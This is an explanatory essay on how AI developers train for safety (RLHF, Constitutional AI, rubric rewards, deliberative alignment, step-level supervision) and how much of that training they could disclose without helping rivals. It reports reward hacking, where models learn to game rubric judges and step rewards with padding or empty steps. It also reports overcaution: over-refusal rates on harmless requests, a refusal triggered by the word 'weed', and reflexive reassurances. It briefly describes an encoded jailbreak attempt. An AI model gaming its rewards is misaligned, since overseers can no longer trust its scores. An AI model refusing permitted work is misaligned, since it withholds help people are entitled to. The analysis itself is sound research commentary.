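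The two sets of comparisons conflicted, since the most helpful reply to a would-be bank robber, for example, is also the most harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful one. A reward model trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger models did so more easily. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest.

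### What the data and the algorithm each do

The formulas and the optimiser were the same for both sets of comparisons, so the difference in behaviour must have come from the data. Anthropic also trained models on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and crowdworkers found them more helpful than the models trained on both sets, but far easier to provoke into harmful answers. This partly supports the critic of AE Studio who expected a model to lose no capability if the people judging its answers ignored harmlessness. However, crowdworkers' preferences are not a test of skill.

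OpenAI made a helpful-only version of a much later model, GPT-4o, for research. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the company removed refusals of safety-related requests from the training examples, then trained the model against a reward model that rewarded complying with every request. Bai and colleagues had warned that anyone who could train a model to be harmless could "flip the sign" and train a harmful one.

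Helpfulness data seems mostly to make a model use abilities it already has. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the model's drift from its starting point, as they would expect if training made only small changes to existing behaviour. They wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills or just concentrates a model on part of what it could already do, though they called the question "perhaps ill-defined". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also cites evidence that post-training has a shallow effect compared with pretraining. If so, a company with a weak base model could not make it strong by copying another company's RLHF.

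### Describing only the harmlessness data

A developer could describe its harmlessness data fully without mentioning its helpfulness data. The description could list the kinds of harmful request covered, the instructions given to crowdworkers, the number of comparisons and the results. A regulator could use this to judge how well the developer had taught its model to refuse. A competitor would learn how to make a model refuse, which Bai and colleagues considered easier than making it helpful, since the model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline. The developer could leave out the comparisons themselves, which could help someone train a harmful model.

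A safety-only description is therefore nearly possible for refusals. It would mainly omit the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness data. Some of Anthropic's early models urged users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy, because training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Google DeepMind likewise says that developers get better results when they mix examples of refusals with helpful answers to ordinary prompts. Readers would need to know the proportions to understand why a model refuses too much or too little, but the proportions alone would not help a rival much.

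Honesty is a harder problem because Anthropic trained for it with the helpfulness data. It told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The resulting reward model also scored a confident, subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. OpenAI also tried to give users what they liked by rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, which it thought had contributed to the model's sycophancy. A report on harmlessness data alone would include none of this. To cover honesty and flattery, a developer would have to say what it asked people to reward and where their judgement was unreliable, though it could still keep the comparisons private.

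Newer safety training is also harder to separate from training for helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, instead of training it to either comply or refuse. When a full answer would be dangerous, the model can suggest a safer alternative or give the information that is safe to share. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, this method improved safety on ambiguous requests, where the same information could be used for good or harm, and made the safe answers more helpful. GPT-5 was also 9 percentage points safer than the earlier model o3 on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, and its answers were more helpful, although the two models differed in other ways.

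Bai and colleagues had similarly hoped for a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the person to drop it. The model could not learn this from their data, because crowdworkers had marked the worse answer and never shown what a good one looked like. Answering a dangerous request well takes more skill than flatly refusing it, because a good answer requires knowledge, tact and an understanding of what the person needs. As developers move safety training from refusals to answers of this kind, descriptions of that training will reveal more about how they make their models helpful.

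### RLHF in current models

Human feedback is now one of several sources of reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, as a standard alternative to RLHF. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against a known solution or running the code. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes training that combines verifiable rewards with the model's own judgements of its work. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, writes that for tasks that are hard to check, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has replaced reward models that give only a score with a generative reward model, and so needs less human labelling.

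*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The model learned first from about nine million examples, then from verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming. Further stages taught it to follow precise instructions and use tools. The researchers left RLHF until last to limit the model's opportunity to game the reward model, which is easier to game than a test with known answers. They also noted that no earlier stage explicitly checked final answers for harmful or incoherent content.

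RLHF made Rufus-Air's answers more appealing but barely changed its other scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests judged by an AI model, its win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The mathematics and instruction-following scores that the researchers monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points, whereas the programming stage had raised a coding score by 7.3 points. A rival would learn little about Rufus-Air's mathematics or programming from a description of its RLHF alone.

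Chang and colleagues also show how another company can use public alignment data. Bai and colleagues had urged developers to share such data and worried that alignment might become a commercial advantage to protect. Four years later, Amazon used 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's dataset for its RLHF stage. An open reward model supplied all the scores, so Amazon did not train on the crowdworkers' choices. Before the researchers filtered the prompts, they noticeably damaged the model's coding and instruction following. Prompts from another public dataset weakened its scientific reasoning, apparently because the reward model could not score the answers reliably. Knowing about these failed attempts can save other developers time, but people reading for safety rarely need this information.

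The alignment tax has not disappeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes alignment as usually involving a trade-off, with losses in areas such as factual recall and creativity. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) measured a tax of 12–16% after applying RLHF to an 8-billion-parameter model with a standard optimiser. The model's score for following exact instructions fell from 59.6 to 47.0. An optimiser that changed the model more gradually preserved more of its capability. The model was below the roughly 10 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax become a bonus, and the much larger Rufus-Air showed almost no tax. Size may partly explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in their data, rewards and optimisers.

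Developers could reasonably leave their choice of optimiser out of a safety report. A better optimiser can reduce the alignment tax regardless of which behaviour the human comparisons reward, and outsiders can test the finished model's safety without knowing which optimiser was used.

The order of training can affect safety directly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained AI agents for safety and helpfulness in separate stages. Agents trained for safety first kept most of their safety gains through the later helpfulness training. When safety came second, the agents ended up much like those trained only for safety. A developer that reports its safety training should therefore also say what training followed, which it can do without giving details.

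Safety training is harder to describe separately when a developer trains for safety and capabilities at the same time. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) treats joint training on several rewards as the realistic setting, and tests the resulting models on safety, needless refusals and mathematics. OpenAI also combined many signals when it trained GPT-4o. In such a run, the weight given to the safety reward only makes sense relative to the other weights, which are part of the recipe for training capabilities.

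DeepSeek keeps more of its training separate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trains an expert model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, programming and instruction following, with rewards suited to each, and then trains a single model to imitate the experts. A developer that trained a safety expert this way could describe it without describing the others. In its model card for V4, however, DeepSeek (2026) says only that this phase typically uses question-and-answer pairs that its researchers produce manually or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on user input. The card does not mention safety training.

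## Training on written principles and rubrics

A developer can describe its harmlessness data separately from its helpfulness data, but Bai, Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, even if the developer publishes them all. In December 2022 Anthropic replaced its human harmlessness labels with a list of written principles, which it called a constitution and which was short enough for anyone to read. Anthropic also wanted to be able to revise the principles without paying for new labels, and to correct the evasiveness its earlier assistant had learned because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

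### Critique, revision and AI feedback

Constitutional training starts with a model that usually complies with harmful requests, because RLHF has trained it only to be helpful. The researchers give it a request meant to elicit a harmful answer, such as how to hack a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then tell it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the hacking. Each request goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then train a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

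The feedback stage resembles RLHF, except that an AI judges harmlessness. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks one according to a written principle. Under one principle, it picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic produced 182,831 AI judgements of harmlessness this way and combined them with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness to train a single reward model. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as in RLHF.

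When the judging model considered one answer 70% likely to be better, using 0.7 as the training target gave much better results than rounding it to 1. When the judging model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained model learned to give extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by keeping the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were, and large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique. The limits on the probabilities would therefore have been more useful to a rival than the constitution, which would have been more useful to a reader interested in safety.

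### Less harm at the same level of helpfulness

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation, and Anthropic turned their choices into Elo scores, which rate each model by how often it wins. Models trained on human labels showed the usual tradeoff, becoming more harmful as they became more helpful. The constitutionally trained models were less harmful at any level of helpfulness. They were also almost never evasive, and usually explained their objection to a request instead of giving a canned refusal.

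The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Anthropic told the crowdworkers who compared the models to prefer an answer that explained its objection when two answers were equally harmless, but it had collected the older human labels without this instruction. The RLHF model therefore lost points for evasiveness that the earlier labellers had rewarded. Some of the improvement probably came from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers.

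These scores measure how people rated conversations, so they do not show that the method made models better at mathematics or programming. The method can still advance capabilities indirectly. If an AI can judge answers by a written principle, a developer can use it to train for any quality that someone can describe, which costs much less than hiring people. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models were better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, and that reasoning step by step improved the larger models further. General capability gains therefore improve the model that judges the answers as well as the model being trained.

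Too much training against the AI's judgements made some models overly harsh and led others to add the same reassurance, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to provocative requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help.

### Rewards from weighted checklists

Verifiable rewards suit mathematics but not medical advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, addressed this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, by writing a rubric for each question. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight for its importance. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

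reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. With one criterion, the weight cancels out and the reward is c₁. If that criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, the formula gives the ordinary verifiable reward for mathematics.

The same formula works for safety. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner sends in some blood results and asks why they are always tired. A developer could grade the answers with either of these rubrics:

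| Weight | Medical rubric | Rubric with a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Identifies iron-deficiency anaemia | Identifies iron-deficiency anaemia |
| 3 | Explains which results point to it | Does not tell the patient to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor |
| 2 | Recommends looking for the cause of the deficiency | Recommends looking for the cause of the deficiency |

Suppose one answer identifies the anaemia and recommends looking for its cause, but doesn't explain the results and tells the patient to stop the blood thinner at once. Under the medical rubric it scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A second answer that omits the dangerous instruction but is otherwise identical also scores 0.7, so training doesn't favour it. Under the other rubric, the dangerous answer still scores 0.7, but the safer one scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0. To make this change, the developer rewrote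 one line of text and kept the same judge, formula and optimiser.

A developer could disclose that line and its 30% share of the total weight without the rest of the rubric.

Real criteria are often harder to sort into safety and capability. One rubric from Scale AI's medical data concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. It gives a weight of 5 to applying the standard formula, which yields 780 units of bicarbonate. It gives the same weight to recommending only about 150 units in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Meeting the second criterion makes an answer both medically better and safer, so the criterion belongs in a capability recipe as much as in a safety report.

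Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Compared with training on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, their best method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations that judges grade by physicians' rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In this method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which worked better than using the formula to add up fixed weights.

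The HealthBench figure should be read with some caution, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the results. The trained model may have learned to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly, as well as giving better medical answers. This can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions, which are graded against known answers.

The formula is easy to copy, but good rubrics take more work to write. In a separate test on HealthBench, models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the AI had seen a reference answer while writing the rubric and 32.0% when it had not, while models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse than question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required. Scale AI published its medical and science rubrics, but a company that paid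 experts for reference answers might well treat the resulting rubrics as trade secrets.

### How far rubrics descend from constitutions

Constitutional training and rubric rewards look closely related. In both, a person writes a description of a good answer, and an AI uses it to produce a training signal. If rubric rewards developed from constitutional training, then a safety method published in 2022 led to a general way of improving models at medicine, science and writing.

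Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that using structured criteria as rewards "has roots in Constitutional AI", which they describe as using a fixed set of principles for every task. They are well placed to know, since they work at Scale AI and some of them helped write *Rubrics as Rewards*.

However, *Rubrics as Rewards* does not cite the Constitutional AI paper. It presents rubrics as an extension of verifiable rewards, and takes the idea of question-specific rubrics from tests such as HealthBench. Its closest reference is to a 2025 safety method that breaks a constitution into separate questions, which it lists as concurrent work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, counts Constitutional AI among the early steps toward explicit criteria. But it also describes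 independent efforts in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety that "gradually converged" on the same design, and traces the word "rubric" to educational testing.

The documents therefore support the claims that the two methods are similar and that a later source acknowledged the earlier method's influence, but not that one method developed directly from the other. Researchers would probably have arrived at rubrics eventually through verifiable rewards and graded tests. Anthropic's paper may have made that happen sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

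### Gaps in the rubric

A model trained against a rubric can learn to get higher scores from the judge model without improving its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes of this, mistakes by the judge and omissions in the rubric. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used a panel of three leading models from different companies to check the judges' grading.

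The weak judge's rewards rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, or credited claims that an answer only implied. With the strong judge, the share judged unmet was much lower, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

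The omissions remained even with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The likely reason is that people find it easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In the rubrics the researchers examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can meet a criterion for a safety warning by adding the same warning to every answer, much as Anthropic's overtrained models reassured everyone. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics, so the evidence for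 it is correlational.

A developer's safety report could therefore truthfully state that its rubrics included safety criteria and that a strong judge applied them, even if the model's answers had become worse. Disclosing the percentages of weight given to rewarding content and to penalising errors would help a regulator judge that risk. It would help a rival very little, since the rival could not reconstruct thousands of rubrics from two percentages.

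Fixing reward hacking also improves capabilities. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that models trained on a fixed rubric stopped improving within a few hundred training steps. So they added a new criterion every hundred steps, gave it half the total weight, and had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of answers. The model then kept improving past 1,000 steps, and people preferred its short fiction to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The researchers wanted better writing and health advice, but the same approach could make it harder for a model to game safety criteria. The researchers, from Oxford and Microsoft, published their method, though a company might have kept it to itself.

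### Teaching a model to reason about a safety policy

In constitutional training, the developer uses the principles to produce judgements, and the model learns from them without being taught the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the principles. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer.

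OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests with the relevant parts of its safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with the same reward model to improve the reasoning.

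In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 a coded message and asks it to reply without revealing what the message says. The model decodes the message and finds a request for a payment method that the police cannot trace. It identifies the code as an attempt to trick it, considers the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and described this as an encouraging example of better capabilities improving safety. The comparison does not show how much the policy training contributed, though, because o1 could reason at length and GPT-4o could not. Reasoning longer about a request might improve the model's decision under many kinds of safety training.

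Commentators disagree about how new the method is. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums it up as "constitutional AI + chain of thought", where chain of thought is the model's written reasoning. OpenAI presents constitutional training as an earlier approach and stresses that its own model, by contrast, learns the rules directly. Neither account shows that OpenAI developed its method from constitutional AI.

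Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well for the narrow purpose of getting a model to follow a content policy. But most of the attacks in OpenAI's tests had been designed for models that did not reason this way. Mowshowitz also argued that reasoning about rules helps a model that already means well to avoid mistakes, while a model with bad aims would only become better at pursuing them. This is again the distinction between willingness and ability, and OpenAI's results do not settle which of the two the training improved.

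OpenAI's account comes close to safety-only disclosure. It explains the safety training step by step, but devotes only a single clause, about first training "an o-style model for helpfulness", to the training that made o1 good at reasoning. A reader can understand how the model learned the policy without learning how OpenAI built a reasoning model. The training examples would be harder to publish because they contain the model's reasoning, which a rival could train on.

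### What safety training can cost

OpenAI's description was enough for others to attempt their own version. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, noted that earlier work had not supplied the policies or data needed to implement the method. They wrote eight policies based on the public rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and had the open model DeepSeek-R1 reason through about 41,000 harmful requests under those policies. They kept the best 1,000 examples, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

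Across five models, safety scores rose by about 40 percentage points on average, while reasoning scores fell by only 1.1 points. The changes in reasoning varied by model and test. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 45.4% to 93.3% on safety but lost three points on reasoning overall. It dropped 5.5 points on a programming test and gained slightly on one mathematics test.

Those scores did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on XSTest, a set of harmless requests meant to expose needless refusals. The original model refused 1.6% of them, compared with 36.4% after training with STAR-1 and 41.2% after training with another method, SafePATH. Both methods also raised the model's safety score on openly harmful requests from 72%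 to 100%. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained with STAR-1 that refused an innocent request because it contained the word "weed".

Only the STAR-1 result is directly relevant to OpenAI's method. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), STAR-1 imitates deliberative alignment, while SafePATH trains a model on a short safety statement that comes before its reasoning. But STAR-1 leaves out the final reinforcement learning, and all its examples start from harmful requests, which might teach a small model to refuse too readily. The lack of harmless examples cannot fully explain the refusals, since SafePATH includes such examples and produced even more refusals.

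The increase in needless refusals also depends on the model. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that STAR-1 raised the rate on the same test only from 10.4% to 14.4% in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. A third method, SafeChain, which copies a stronger model's reasoning without a written policy, lowered the rate to 1.2%. But *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that SafeChain gave only limited protection against harmful requests, so its low rate of needless refusals may simply mean that the model rarely refuses anything.

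Safety training can reduce a model's skill as well as its willingness to answer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested three methods that copy a larger model's safety reasoning, including STAR-1 and SafeChain. These methods lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score from 67.7% to between 62.9% and 64.5%. Training on short refusals without reasoning did more damage to a very small model, which then refused 83.6% of harmless requests.

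OpenAI's results and these later tests are compatible. Using the published idea, outsiders reproduced much of the safety gain but did not reliably keep the model useful. That may be because they used small models, or because keeping the model useful depends heavily on OpenAI's unpublished data and reinforcement learning. If the second explanation is right, the unpublished details would be valuable to a rival mainly because they keep safety training from making the product worse. A regulator could still test the finished model on both harmful and harmless requests to learn whether OpenAI had avoided that problem.

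The effect of training on reasoning examples also depends on which model wrote them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six others. When a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained a 14-billion-parameter student, the student's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48–57%. Larger teachers lowered scores less, though they were not consistently better at making their students safe. Students evidently acquire some of the teacher's general ability, or lack of it, along with the policy. This gives a developer with a strong model a reason to withhold the examples that model wrote, even if the developer publishes the policy.

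Pathmanathan and Huang also found that students kept some unsafe habits from before the training. When a student answered a harmful request eight times, often several answers were safe and others were unsafe, and the unsafe ones were closer to what the original model would have produced. Choosing the answer least like the original model's cut the success rate of attacks by 28–35% on average across three tests, but somewhat reduced general ability. Outsiders can do this with open models. For a closed model, they would need access to the version from before safety training, and a written description of the method would not be enough.

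## Supervising the steps of a model's reasoning

Developers mostly use human feedback, written principles and rubrics to judge a model's finished answers, but they can also judge the reasoning behind those answers. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. If a pupil's two mistakes in a sum cancel out, a teacher who checks only the answer gives full marks, but one who checks each step catches the first mistake.

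Safety was one of the main reasons for proposing process supervision. A model rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways that people would not approve of or even understand. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) pointed out that people have to understand a step before they can judge it, so process supervision favours reasoning that people can follow. They hoped this would eventually help people notice a system that used deception or manipulation to make its results look good.

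### Similar answers, better reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on school arithmetic problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. They considered the second error more important for safety, because a computer can easily check an answer but will miss bad reasoning behind it.

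The kind of supervision made little difference to the models' answers but much more to their reasoning. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate people's full solutions got 22.3% wrong. The best model that learned by reinforcement directly from final answers made a wrong step in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with people's judgements of each step. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

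Models could also learn sound reasoning without step labels. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right made predictions that matched people's step labels more closely than its own training labels. Reinforcement learning with that reward model cut the rate of wrong steps to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and thought it might be specific to their set of problems.

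On this evidence, process supervision looked like a safety method with little effect on capability, so a developer could have described it in full without helping a rival much.

### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

About six months later, OpenAI tried process supervision on harder problems with far more data. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics test. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or, if ambiguous, neutral. The resulting training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

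The labels stop at the first error, so process supervision gives more information than outcome supervision only when a solution is wrong, by showing where the first mistake is. Stopping there made the comparison fairer and kept the labelling work low, since a person who judges a solution without knowing the answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention because it can be unclear what counts as a correct step once an earlier step is wrong.

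When choosing solutions to label, OpenAI's researchers looked for ones that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because obvious mistakes reveal little about the reward model's weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this method, called active learning, was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

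solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a solution has four steps, and the reward model assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.40 of being correct. The solution's score is the product, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.40, or about 0.34. With 0.95 for the last step, the score would have been about 0.80, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. The rule also penalises length slightly, since twenty steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score instead made little difference to the results.

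OpenAI tested the process-supervised reward model by having it choose among many solutions to the same problem. For each of 500 MATH problems kept out of training, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the one the reward model scored highest was right 78.2% of the time. The researchers also used more than 200 questions from calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics exams that were too recent to have been in the pretraining data. With 100 solutions per question, the process-supervised reward model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised one and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

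The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, which made them hard to compare fairly. So the researchers used the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label marking the whole attempt as wrong and much more from one marking where the error is. They attribute the earlier DeepMind result to scale, since a small amount of process supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision can perform about equally well.

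### The claim of a negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. However, they compared it with outcome supervision rather than comparing one model before and after safety training. If the outcome-supervised score counts as the "before" score, the tax on the exam questions is 63.8 − 72.9 = −9.1 points. They made the claim for mathematics and said nobody knew how far it would extend beyond that.

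OpenAI also didn't use reinforcement learning to train the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, on the step scores. The reward model therefore only picked out solutions that the generator could already write, some of them very rarely. For one trigonometry problem, the generator succeeded in about one attempt in a thousand, and the reward model found a correct solution. Selecting solutions this way helps anyone who can generate that many attempts, but it doesn't show that rewarding each step would teach a model to reason better.

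The experiment also did not measure safety. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and makes it easier for developers to see what they are rewarding. Both arguments are plausible, but DeepMind's count of wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer is better evidence.

OpenAI released all the labels with the paper. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) call them the most widely used dataset for process supervision. Someone interested only in safety could have learned most of what mattered from the paper's arguments and error rates. The labels were more useful to people who wanted to build a better mathematics model.

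### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements. Two common alternatives, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), are asking an AI judge about each step and estimating a step's quality from what happens after it.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how to estimate a score for each step of a solution. A model continues the solution many times from that step, and the score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the score is 0.75. This takes a lot of computation, so one method, OmegaPRM, searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the part of the solution where it could be.

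These estimates can be wrong because a model can recover from a bad step, or reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the resulting labels noisy and less useful for training than those from AI judges or people. The researchers then kept only the solutions where the estimates and an AI judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of 860,000 examples. A reward model trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the estimates. Another method, PRIME, skips the separate labelling stage. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives step rewards from labels on final answers and keeps updating the reward model during training.

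Rahman and colleagues labelled steps without using human labellers or known answers. They had an open model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A reward model trained on the votes was slightly better at finding errors than one trained on the judgements of a checker that had seen the right answer. Seeing the answer seems to have misled the checker, which approved flawed steps when the solution ended correctly and rejected sound ones when it ended incorrectly.

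They then used their reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Its average score on six mathematics tests reached 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers. The evidence for rewarding individual steps is weaker than this suggests, because the reward in the best run was a single verdict on the whole solution, which the reward model gave after explaining its view of each step. Training with a reward model that labelled the steps without explanation produced an average score of only 44.1%.

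A checker that works without known answers could help with both scalable oversight and training on problems nobody has solved. *ScalePRM* presents such a checker only as a way to improve mathematical reasoning, but a safety team could have written nearly the same paper.

### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons at length, which it had trained without relying on process supervision. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic, rewarding only a correct final result and the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not constrain the reasoning itself because it suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might stop the model from finding better ways to reason.

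DeepSeek had tried step rewards and reported several difficulties. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive at scale. A model also learns to exploit the reward model, which the developer must then retrain. DeepSeek still thought step scores were good for ranking finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used them, but not worth using in large-scale reinforcement learning.

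*Stop Summation* (2025) describes three ways that models exploited step rewards. One model, trained on the sum of its step rewards, learned to write steps of thinking and avoid the steps that would solve the problem, where it could be wrong. Another put its whole solution into one enormous step. A third wrote something meaningless and stopped, because the reward model scored each step with no information about whether more steps would follow. Adding a check of the final answer helped, though one run with doubled step rewards still collapsed. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also describes step rewards as easier to game than rewards based on known answers, with models padding their solutions with empty steps.

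Outcome rewards have their own drawback, roughly the one DeepMind had warned about. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained on outcomes. The models gave the right answer 80.1% of the time, but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of cases. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers but no sound arguments. Common faults included guessing from a few examples. Both models are now old, and these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones reason, but they show that a model can score highly even when much of its reasoning is unsound.

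Whether process supervision has a negative alignment tax depends on how a developer uses it. In OpenAI's experiment, it improved the choice among finished solutions, but DeepSeek found that its benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. DeepSeek's account of its failures can help a rival avoid months of work on the same attempt. Readers concerned with safety also need part of that account, because it explains why nobody checked the model's reasoning during training.

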